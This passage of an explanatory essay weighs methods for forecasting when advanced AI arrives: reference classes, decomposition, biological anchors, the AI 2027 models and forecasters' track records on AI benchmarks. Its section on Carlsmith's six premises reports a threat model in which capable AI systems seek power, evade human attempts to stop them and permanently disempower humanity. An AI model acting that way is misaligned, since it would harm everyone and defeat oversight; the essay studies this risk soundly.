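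Yudkowsky's objection can also be abused because, as in the broken-leg problem, anyone can find a reason why their own case is special. Railway planners always know of something that makes their railway different, and they still go over budget.

In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later wrote *AI 2027*, made a different criticism. He argued that people had begun to use "outside view" for many things besides reference classes, including extending trends, averaging experts' opinions and distrusting claims that sound strange. They then cited the evidence for reference classes as if it supported all of these. Kokotajlo recommended dropping the term and naming the specific method. This would help the minister see that a study of railway budgets is not evidence that strange-sounding forecasts are usually wrong.

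The same dispute continued in 2025, when the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*. Both took decades to change the economy, they argued, because people had to reorganise their work around them. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that people were already adopting AI much faster than they had adopted those technologies. It also argued that AI able to do research could speed up its own development, which electricity could not.

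Researchers can test part of this disagreement by recording how quickly hospitals or law firms adopt AI. But the slow adoption of electricity is evidence about how inventions spread, not about how soon people can make them. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, AI able to do most jobs could exist in 2030 and take until 2050 to change most workplaces. The minister needs to decide which of those two dates the budget depends on before choosing which past technologies to compare with AI.

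### Can past cases give a probability of catastrophe?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, had earlier argued that probability estimates for human extinction caused by AI need a basis in either similar past cases or a trustworthy theory, and have neither.

They described a spectrum of how closely past cases resemble the one being forecast. A coin's past tosses are an excellent guide to its next toss. An insurer's estimate of a driver's risk may change by perhaps 20% depending on which past drivers it uses for comparison, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political events are harder still. In 2015, a Greek exit from the euro would have had no exact precedent, but the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock pointed out that it belonged to broader groups, such as failed negotiations and withdrawals from international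 agreements. Tetlock thought that comparison could help even with events as surprising as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

Narayanan and Kapoor replied that extinction caused by AI is much further from anything in the past. Forecasters have tried comparing it with animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. They argued that none of these comparisons shows whether people can build superintelligent AI or will lose control of it. By contrast, scientists can estimate how often large asteroid impacts happen, even though none has wiped out humanity, because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics well enough.

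Forecasters also cannot earn trust in their AI forecasts through their scores on other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor imagined one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. The second would report a one-in-a-million risk as one in a hundred. If the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, showing reliably that the first forecaster was better would take about a trillion forecasts with the Brier score, and about a hundred million with the logarithmic score, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily.

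Narayanan and Kapoor objected to using these numbers in public policy, not to academics making such forecasts. They argued that a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification that reasonable people can accept. But their argument counts equally against confident low estimates. If no past case is informative, a minister has no more basis for 0.01% than for 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that the burden of proof falls on those who want restrictions, which is a view about politics, not probability. Governments also prepare for some dangers without agreeing on how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues note that defence planners do this for plausible and serious contingencies.

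Another reply is to use many imperfect reference classes instead of looking for a perfect one. Freitas-Groff collected dozens and reached starting probabilities of AI-caused extinction by 2070 ranging from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. One group covered species that died out after a more capable species appeared, as many large animals did after humans arrived. Its weighted average probability over fifty years was 6.7%. Another group covered suggested threats to humanity, such as asteroids and supernovae, and averaged about 0.005%, less than a thousandth of the first figure.

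Averaging does not remove this disagreement, because someone has to choose the weights and the kind of average. For the species comparison, Freitas-Groff got 0.5% instead of 6.7% with a geometric mean, which gives large values less influence. Some classes also contain hardly any information. No invention has caused human extinction, and nobody would be alive to record it if one had, so an estimate based on past inventions depends mostly on the forecaster's starting assumption.

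Still, listing reference classes makes disagreements easier to locate. People often complain about "reference class tennis", in which each side keeps answering the other's comparison with its own. Freitas-Groff replied that a list of classes at least shows which comparison a person must rely on to reach a high or low number. Someone who thinks the risk is high is probably relying on what humans did to other animals, and critics can then ask whether AI systems would compete with people for resources in the same way.

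### What no choice of class can settle

This difficulty is much older than AI, and philosophers call it the reference class problem. A smoker who runs marathons belongs to the class of smokers, the class of runners and the much smaller class of smokers who run, and each class has a different death rate. In *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argued that the problem affects all the main accounts of probability, not only those that define it as a frequency.

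Treating a probability as a person's degree of belief about a single case seems to avoid the need for a reference class. Hájek replied that this works only if the account gives no advice about what to believe. If it tells people to base their beliefs on frequencies or evidence, they must choose which frequencies to use. Jonathan Fuller made a similar proposal in medicine, treating probabilities as degrees of belief about individual patients. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, responded that this misidentifies the problem and so does not solve it.

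Hájek suggested treating every probability as relative to a condition. Under Laplace's assumptions, the chance of AGI within ten years is 12% given 70 failed years and 40% given 14. Both statements are correct, so there is no single true number to find, but the minister still has to choose one to plan by. More arithmetic with either class won't help the minister choose, but evidence might, for example about whether the failures before 2012 had causes that no longer apply.

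The choice of reference class matters less when the classes lead to the same decision. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, gives the example of someone thinking of founding a start-up, who can look at the success rates of all start-ups, all new businesses, and start-ups founded by friends. If every rate is low, it hardly matters which is the right one. A minister who would act on any probability of AGI by 2036 above 5% would act on either 12% or 40%, but might not act on the probability from Davidson's formula with a first-year chance of 1/300.

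Comparison can also help with narrower questions about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor support forecasting AI milestones and economic effects, since these are neither unique nor rare and a forecaster can build up a record on them. Sempere notes that more systematic historical data, such as on the price of computing power and the performance of models, would make this easier, although some of these datasets already exist.

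The economist's forecast contains a question of this kind. It assumes that companies will keep adding computing power at the recent rate, which depends on their finishing new data centres and power stations on schedule. Planners have finished many large construction projects like these, with budgets and deadlines. The economist could find out how late those projects usually were and delay the expected growth in computing power by that much.

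## Does breaking a question into parts make AI forecasts more accurate?

If the economist corrects only the construction schedule, the forecast date becomes a combination of parts. Decomposition means deliberately splitting up the whole question this way. It is attractive for AGI because some of the parts, such as the price of computing power, have long records.

Quantities usually split into parts that multiply or add. A company can forecast its sales by multiplying the size of the market by its own share, or by adding up forecasts for each region. A forecaster can split an event into scenarios. Suppose there is a 30% chance of a long chip shortage, and AGI by 2036 has a 20% chance with a shortage and a 50% chance without one. The overall chance is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.5, or 41%. A forecaster can also list the steps that must all happen and multiply their probabilities:

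*P*(A, B and C) = *P*(A) × *P*(B given A) × *P*(C given A and B)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. The formula is always correct, but people have to estimate the probabilities, and they may be worse at that than at estimating the answer directly.

### When does splitting a number help?

MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, tested whether breaking a question into parts improves estimates, using 280 people recruited through a newspaper advertisement. They randomly assigned people to guess a number directly or estimate its parts. The ten numbers came from almanacs and fact books, so the researchers knew the right answers. The table shows the factor by which estimates were typically too high or too low.

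| Number to estimate | Direct guess | Calculated from parts |
|---|---|---|
| Car accidents per year | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Bushels of wheat grown in the world per year | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US in square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
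| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents | 1.2 | 1.4 |

MacGregor and Armstrong predicted that splitting a question into parts would help people estimate numbers that are very large and very uncertain, because people have little intuition for millions and billions. For example, an earlier paper by Armstrong misprinted 66.5 million as 66.5 billion, and later researchers repeated the figure without questioning it.

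The prediction mostly held. Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six numbers with seven or more digits, although the gains for shoes and trousers could easily be due to chance. The paper reports a roughly 20-fold improvement, but that figure is the median difference between the two columns. Dividing one column by the other gives a smaller but still large median improvement of about fourfold.

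Splitting made the estimates worse for three of the four smaller numbers. The worst case was Argentine immigrants, where people disagreed as widely about each part as about the total, so the parts were just as hard to guess. The wheat harvest was much better suited to splitting, because the total was hard to guess and the parts were easier.

MacGregor and Armstrong reanalysed two earlier studies and found that splitting a question into parts had improved estimates of all nine very large, uncertain numbers but made no overall difference to the other six. However, splitting did little to reduce overconfidence. In the new experiment, people who guessed directly expected 39% of their answers to be within 10% of the truth, but 11% were. People who estimated the parts expected 33% of their answers to be that close, but 9% were.

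MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, recommends splitting a question only when forecasters can estimate the parts more accurately or more confidently than the whole. It also suggests splitting the same question in several ways and combining the results.

The number of years until AGI is very uncertain, but its size is familiar. The number of calculations needed to train AGI is both uncertain and enormous, so it seems closer to the wheat harvest example. But it could equally resemble the Argentine immigrants example if nobody can estimate the parts either, and we can't look up the answer to check.

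### How errors in the parts combine

Suppose a number is the product of four parts, and the estimate of each part is typically wrong by a factor of 2. If the errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, so they partly cancel. For *n* parts that are each typically wrong by a factor *f*, the typical error of the product is a factor of:

*f*^√(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the errors in any two parts, measured on a logarithmic scale. With four independent errors, the exponent is 2 and the product is typically wrong by a factor of 4. With a correlation of 0.5, the exponent is √10, or 3.16, and the product is typically wrong by a factor of about 9. If the errors always have the same direction and size, the product is typically wrong by a factor of 16.

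Whether to split therefore depends on how good the direct guess would be. If someone's direct guess is typically wrong by a factor of 5, splitting would improve the forecast if the errors in the parts' estimates were independent, but worsen it if they had a correlation of 0.5. Splitting each of the four parts in two would raise the typical error from a factor of 4 to a factor of 7, even with independent errors, if the estimates of the new parts were no better than those of the old ones.

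Errors are likely to be correlated when one person estimates every part. An analyst who is too optimistic about AI will probably overestimate both how much companies will spend and how quickly researchers will find better algorithms. The economist could reduce this problem by asking a different specialist about each part, without telling any of them what the others said.

### Tests on real forecasts

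The best results for forecasts, as opposed to estimates of things that have already happened, such as last year's wheat harvest, come from series with plenty of past data. In *Decomposition by Causal Forces*, Armstrong, Collopy and Yokum made 800 forecasts of 12 series after separating causes that push a series in different directions. For instance, more traffic raises the number of road deaths, while safer cars lower it. The typical error fell by more than half for the nine series that fully or partly met the researchers' conditions for splitting, but hardly changed for the other three.

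A manufacturing firm predicted its sales more accurately when forecasters separated the sources of demand, according to a summary of *The Folly of Forecasting*. The separation also made it harder for some employees to slip in optimistic figures. *Decomposition of Time-Series by Level and Change* (Tessier and Armstrong, 2015) reports that splitting forecasts into parts generally reduced error by 35% in earlier research.

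Few studies have tested whether splitting a question into parts improves forecasts. A 2006 survey by Lawrence and colleagues, quoted by the blogger niplav (2024) in a review of the evidence, found that researchers had rarely compared split forecasts with a control group's. Many of the proposed methods rested on faith that splitting must help. Lawrence and colleagues also warned that splitting can reduce accuracy when the parts are less familiar than the whole, or when people tire of making so many judgements.

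Forecasts of single events are closer to AGI forecasts, and most of the recent tests on them use language models. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) had AI systems forecast 500 questions about late 2025, with and without splitting them into subquestions. In the split version, an AI agent wrote three to five subquestions for each question, and GPT-5 researched and forecast them. Gemini 3 Pro then read all this material and gave a final probability.

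The Brier score improved from 0.141 to 0.132. When Bosse and colleagues resampled the questions 10,000 times, the split version scored better 94.4% of the time, so the gain is probably real but could be luck. The improvement came entirely from calibration, and the forecasts became slightly worse at separating events that happened from those that didn't. The split version also used extra research, most of it done two days later. Gemini did not have to multiply anything, so the result is evidence for thinking about subquestions but not for calculating an answer from them.

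niplav did test the calculation. GPT-4 answered 100 questions from the forecasting platform Metaculus, either directly or by listing the necessary steps and multiplying their conditional probabilities. Its average logarithmic score, on which zero is perfect, improved from −0.439 to −0.206. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability it gave to what actually happened rose from about 64% to 81%. niplav had put a 75% chance on the opposite result.

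The comparison behind this apparently large gain was uneven. The split version could reason before answering, while the direct version had to reply with only a number, and niplav suspects that this explains the improvement. The choice of questions may also have helped. According to Bosse and colleagues, about 70% of yes-or-no questions on Metaculus resolve as "no", so a method that lowers probabilities would score well on them even if it added no insight.

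Breaking questions into parts has shown less benefit for people. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), participants forecast more accurately with an AI assistant than without one. One assistant had instructions to behave like a superforecaster, which included breaking hard problems into parts, but its users did not do significantly better than those with a "noisy" comparison assistant. The instructions also contained other advice, so the experiment did not isolate the effect of decomposition.

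Splitting a question into parts can at least reveal contradictions in a forecaster's answers. In April 2019, Gomez, Rios and colleagues asked 96 people how likely three public figures were to each take a particular action within 30 days (*Forecasting Adversarial Actions Using Judgment Decomposition-Recomposition*, 2024). One question was whether Theresa May, then the British prime minister, would call an election. Participants also estimated her chance of success if she did, and the lowest chance of success at which she would call one. Someone who put her chance above that minimum but thought she was unlikely to call an election would be contradicting themselves.

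About 30% of the initial forecasts contradicted the forecaster's own estimates of the parts, and nearly two-thirds of participants contradicted themselves at least once. When asked to forecast again, most people left their forecast unchanged. Three events are too few to measure accuracy well, but the minister could use the same check on advisers. An adviser whose date for AGI does not match their own estimates of the parts has to change one or the other.

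### Do long chains make events look too unlikely?

An outcome that depends on several likely steps can itself be unlikely. If it requires six steps, and each has an 80% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the outcome has a 26% chance. At 90% per step, it has a 53% chance. A forecaster who slightly underestimates every step will therefore greatly underestimate the chance of the outcome.

Yudkowsky calls this the "multiple-stage fallacy". His main example is an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to become the Republican presidential candidate. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump passed the first four, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

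The market price suggests that the later stages had become much more likely once Trump had passed the earlier ones, and that Silver had not allowed for this. The price is better evidence against the 2% estimate than Trump's victory, which alone does not prove the estimate wrong because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen.

Treating related stages as independent can make a forecast far too low. Suppose Trump was equally likely to be a strong candidate, with a 90% chance of passing each of six stages, or a weak one, with a 10% chance. His overall chance of passing any one stage is then 50%, and multiplying six of these gives 1.6%. But a candidate who passes the first stage is probably strong, so his chance of passing the second is 82%, and if he passes that too, his chance of passing the third is 89%. Multiplying the conditional probabilities for all six stages gives 27%.

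Yudkowsky thinks that even people who know this rule don't adjust enough, because imagining a surprise changes their beliefs less than seeing one. They may also overlook other routes to the same outcome. People also tend to avoid probabilities close to 100%, so anyone who wants an event to look unlikely can list more stages.

Jeff Kaufman, the other target of the criticism, objected to it. He had used a long chain of probabilities to estimate the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. He replied that his probabilities were already conditional and that no alternative route seemed nearly as likely as the main one. He also wanted to see how well such estimates had done in practice before anyone called them a fallacy. In the later discussion, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament team, recalled that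 its best forecasters had used the method all the time.

Both sides have a point, since the formula is sound but people can still put biased numbers into it. The bias can also make a forecast too high, as when a forecaster lists many ways something *could* happen and gives each a modest probability. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. niplav's experiment is weak evidence that multiplying doesn't always do harm, but GPT-4 chose its own steps there, and nothing in the setup encouraged it to pad the list.

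### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known event chain about AI comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written for Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith considered AI systems that can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain from having power over people. He estimated the chance that they would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070, meaning one that destroys humanity's long-term potential.

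In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to review the argument and give their own probabilities. The probability of each premise in the table is conditional on the premises above it being true.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
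| Safe systems are much harder to build than ones that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 25% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

When the superforecasters estimated the chance of all six together, their combined answer was 1%, about five times the product of their separate answers. We would expect this gap if Yudkowsky's criticism is right. It may also come from how the answers were combined, because the average of several people's products can be much higher than the product of their average answers.

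Splitting the question did show where the two sides disagreed. The superforecasters were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises and much less worried about the last three. The biggest gap was over whether people would fail to stop AI systems that had begun to seek power. The overall figures of 5% and 1% would not have shown this. Splitting also lets researchers look for evidence on one premise at a time, as *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) did with a closely related set of claims.

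Small changes in the probabilities of the premises make a large difference to the result if they all go in the same direction. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five raises Carlsmith's result from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 2%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate to more than 10%, a change that would require only slightly higher probabilities for each premise.

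Carlsmith accepted much of the multiple-stage objection. Readers may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and the number of premises may affect the answer. Catastrophe could come by other routes, which makes the product of the premises' probabilities a lower bound. To check for these effects, Carlsmith restated the argument with fewer premises, and again as an argument that things would go well. But he pointed out that a direct forecast can hide how many things have to happen, and that bias in one method does not show that another is better.

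Hardly any of the premises in this chain are tested forecasts. The premise that people can build such systems drew on earlier investigations of AI progress. There is now some evidence about incentives, as Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, note that one coding agent was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025. The premises about whether AI systems would seek power and whether people could stop them are still judgements, and most of the disagreement is about those premises.

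### Biological anchors

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive usually break a quantity, rather than an event, into parts. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on "biological anchors", also written for Open Philanthropy, was the most influential of these forecasts for several years. It estimated when someone would be able to afford enough computing power to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

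Cotra estimated how much computing the training would take with 2020 algorithms, how quickly better algorithms would reduce that amount, how quickly computing would get cheaper, and how much a developer would be willing to spend. The forecast date is when that spending would first buy enough computing for the training.

Data existed on the price of computing, on past spending and, to a lesser extent, on algorithms. Nobody had data on the amount of computing required, so Cotra estimated it from comparisons with biology. The lowest estimate was the computing a human brain does while a person grows up, roughly 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computing done by animals' nervous systems over evolution, roughly 10⁴¹. Other comparisons gave estimates in between, and Cotra weighted them all by judgement.

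These weights affected the forecast more than anything in the price data. Even if the amount of affordable computing, adjusted for better algorithms, doubled every year, it would take about 56 years to get from the lowest anchor to the highest. Cotra's median was near 2050, and in 2022 she moved it to about 2040.

In a 2021 essay, Yudkowsky argued that the anchors had almost no bearing on the question, because brains and artificial systems use computing so differently that the amount one needs is very weak evidence of the amount the other needs. He also pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a similar comparison in 1988 to predict human-level machines by about 2010. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that he used the framework to put rough bounds on the date, not to pinpoint it.

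Karnofsky's defence is reasonable, but many readers expected more of the model than his defence requires. A minister could learn something from the model about whether AGI this century was a serious possibility, but could not use it to choose between 2030 and 2036, because the untested part alone spanned a range of decades.

### The AI 2027 models

The timelines model published with *AI 2027* in April 2025 had a more direct input, METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. It forecast when AI would be able to do the work of the best programmers at an AI company. One version extended METR's trend to a task length that the forecasters judged sufficient for that work. Another estimated when AI would master a set of research tasks, then added time for the differences between those tasks and real work.

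The data covered the recent growth in task length, but the forecasters had to judge what length would be enough, how much AI would speed up AI research, and whether growth would become faster than exponential. In the faster-than-exponential case, they assumed that each doubling would take 10% less time than the one before.

Under this assumption, if the first doubling takes four months, the next takes 3.6 months, then 3.24, and so on. An unlimited number of doublings would take 4 ÷ 0.1, or 40 months. Task length would become infinite in just over three years, so it would hardly matter what length the forecasters had chosen as sufficient.

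In June 2025, the physicist and writer titotal published a long critique of the *AI 2027* model, with its accelerating growth curve as a central point. He argued that the curve had little support in the data, that it made the result strangely insensitive to how capable AI was at the start, and that a graph the team had shared did not show the model's real output. The *AI 2027* team accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model. They kept the possibility of accelerating growth, partly because an AI system that could do tasks of any length would have an infinite task length, which steady exponential growth would never reach.

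That argument is a reason to expect the curve to bend upwards eventually, but not a reason to expect it within the next three years. S-curves pose a similar problem, because forecasters cannot tell from the data when growth will slow down.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, two of the forecasters behind the model, have since confirmed that the graph contained an error. The forecast looks more accurate when judged by the model's output than by the graph. By February 2026, task lengths were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical path from the model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the line on the graph. Lifland and Kokotajlo have also lowered their estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. That estimate was one of the judgements used in the model, and it was hard to get right even though it described the recent past.

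The team's newer AI Futures Model, released in December 2025, covers more of the process, including slower growth in computing power and in the number of human researchers, and AI's own contribution to research. In one calculation by Lifland and Kokotajlo, allowing for the slower growth moved the projected date for AI automating all coding from late 2027 to mid-2028, and the date for superintelligence from mid-2029 to mid-2030.

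Kokotajlo and Lifland built a more detailed model, but their forecasts still differed. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation was 2029, and Lifland's was in the early 2030s. Kokotajlo expected going from there to superintelligence to take about one year, and Lifland about two. They had the same data and could use the same equations, so most of the gap must come from the inputs each had to estimate using their own judgment.

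### Can tested parts make an untested whole credible?

Suppose a forecast is the product of four numbers. Researchers have tested the methods used to estimate three of them, and those estimates are typically wrong by 20%. The fourth is a guess that is typically wrong by a factor of 10. If the errors are independent, the forecast will typically be wrong by a factor of 10.2, and knowing the three tested numbers exactly would reduce that only to 10.

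Biological anchors roughly followed this pattern, combining decent data on prices with a guess about the computing required. The *AI 2027* models relied instead on guesses about how long a task AI must be able to complete and how much AI speeds up research. Improving the tested parts is still useful, but the whole forecast can't be much more accurate than its least accurate important part.

The analyst also has to choose the right parts and combine them correctly. An analyst might forecast computing power and algorithms perfectly and still get the date wrong because the model left out a shortage of electricity. Testing each part separately would not reveal the omission. Agreement between two models is also weak evidence that they are right if both use METR's trend as an input. MacGregor's advice to split a question in several ways works best when the versions have as little in common as possible.

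However, a hindcast could test the combination itself. An analyst could give the AI Futures Model only the data available in 2022 and have it forecast when AI would first complete hour-long programming tasks. It would be hard to choose the inputs that rely on judgment fairly, since everyone now knows how quickly AI improved. Several people could write down a rule for setting those inputs before running the test, and apply the same rule to multiple past milestones. Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing influential AI models with outcomes in this way, and publishing how much each assumption affects the result.

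The economist could measure straight away how much each input affects the forecast date by changing one input at a time. If a reasonable change in the assumed price of chips moves the date by six months, but a reasonable change in the definition of AGI moves it by ten years, then a good record of forecasting chip prices should add very little to the minister's confidence in the 2036 date.

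## Have forecasters with proven skill elsewhere forecast AI well?

Somebody has to estimate the inputs, however the economist splits up the question. The minister could ask superforecasters, who have proved accurate on questions about elections, wars and prices. Some have also forecast questions about AI, and enough of those have now resolved to show whether their skill transferred.

Superforecasters' AI forecasts test the people who make them, not a written procedure. Superforecasters use methods others can learn, such as starting from comparison cases, but they also rely on talent, practice and general knowledge. If they forecast AI badly, their methods may not be the reason.

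### The 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, and most of the others were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. Participants first forecast alone and then debated in groups of only superforecasters or only experts, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Each group of superforecasters then joined a group of experts for another debate, after which everyone could revise their forecasts. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on the questions about 2024 and 2030.

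The Forecasting Research Institute has since scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that have resolved. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probability each group had given to the AI results that later occurred.

| What happened | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
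| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice exams) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and superforecasters were further off. The four outcomes were not independent, because the same advances in language models raised all the scores. If they had been independent, the chance of all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' figures and about 1 in 500 on the experts', which favours the experts by a factor of 65. If a single surprise explained all four, the chance could be as high as that of the least likely outcome, 2.3% for superforecasters and 8.6% for experts, which favours the experts by a factor of only about 4.

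Superforecasters and subject experts were almost equally accurate across all 38 questions. Superforecasters made up for less accurate forecasts elsewhere by doing better on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, compared with median forecasts of 320,000 and 600,000 tonnes. Superforecasters seem to expect less change from any new technology than its experts do. This tendency made their forecasts more accurate on hydrogen and less accurate on AI, so it doesn't necessarily mean that they understood either subject.

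Both groups easily beat a sample of educated members of the public. But individual participants, on average, did not beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, though it still did not beat the trend formula. These results are encouraging for the economist's procedure, but the formulas did well partly because many of the 38 questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, unlike AI benchmarks.

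The Forecasting Research Institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

### An early warning

Another set of forecasts, which resolved while the tournament was still running, suggested that generalists underestimated AI progress. In 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts of benchmark scores from Hypermind, a forecasting platform. Its forecasters expected AI to score about 13% on the MATH benchmark by the middle of 2022. The actual score was 50%, set shortly before the forecast resolved by a new model called Minerva. The previous record was 7%.

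The tournament's superforecasters gave their first answers at around the same time, and many had apparently not heard of Minerva. They gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would be above 55% in 2024. It reached 69.6% by June 2023 (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). The AI experts' first answers were much higher, perhaps because they knew about Minerva.

Steinhardt judged the Metaculus crowd about as good as his own forecasts, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and, last, Hypermind's forecasters. Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, so professional knowledge of AI was not essential, although people who choose to answer questions about AI benchmarks probably follow the subject. The ranking is based on only two benchmarks, and Steinhardt had to judge the tournament before its questions resolved. A participant also recalled that Hypermind's software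 limited how wide a range people could enter, which would make them look overconfident however skilled they were.

### The expert panel

The institute began a longer-running study in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys in which experts, superforecasters and the public give numerical forecasts about AI. The experts include computer scientists, economists and people who work in technology.

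Its early questions about AI's abilities have mostly resolved in the same direction as the tournament's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a median forecast of 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030 on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. AI systems reached 33% soon after the survey closed and 53% by the end of 2025.

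Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed its forecasts in October 2026 and found more misses of this kind. Most panelists expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Todd forecast 32% for the end of 2026, higher than most, but the best score was 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion by July.

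Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, while leaders of AI companies were usually a little too optimistic. The company leaders' timing would have been about right if readers had taken "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months".

Early results from such a panel exaggerate how often forecasters underestimated AI progress. A forecast for 2030 that is too low can be proved wrong in 2026 if AI passes the predicted score, but one that is too high can't be proved wrong until 2030. Misses counted before the deadline will therefore be mainly underestimates, even if forecasters erred equally in both directions. This bias matters less for the 2026 forecasts, since the year is nearly over, and it can't explain why AI passed a 2030 forecast within months.

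### Solving famous problems

The largest misses were in mathematics. The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions, each with a $1 million prize. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Todd reports that their median date for AI solving an unsolved problem of this class was about 2054. AI appears to have solved one, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years before that median date. By October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

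Forecasters who were watching more closely did little better. The panel's median expert gave a 60% chance of AI solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium problem by 2040. Todd, who usually expected faster progress than the rest of the panel, gave only a 7% chance of this happening by December 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of a solution that year at 5%. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did predict such progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

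Todd's mistake came from believing that AI would find it much harder to have new ideas than to solve hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath. The difference turned out to be small. Extending the trend in FrontierMath scores would not have revealed this, because a forecaster would also have had to judge what score would show that AI could solve an open problem.

One early success does not refute a median of 2054, since a researcher with that median could still have thought 2026 possible. Surveys of AI researchers are also sensitive to wording, so Grace and colleagues got very different dates for two similar milestones. Researchers in an older survey did better. In 2016 Katja Grace asked 352 AI scientists when AI would do things like fold laundry, write school essays and play Angry Birds, and Alexander found at first glance in *Through a Glass Darkly* that they had been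 about right. Nobody chose the researchers in either survey for their forecasting skill, so their misses show only that knowing about AI is not enough to forecast it well.

### Where forecasters were right or expected too much

People who follow AI closely can make good forecasts of its progress a year ahead. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey from the AI Digest, a group that explains AI developments to the public. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience with AI, usually five years or less. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with what happened.

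| Measure | Value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

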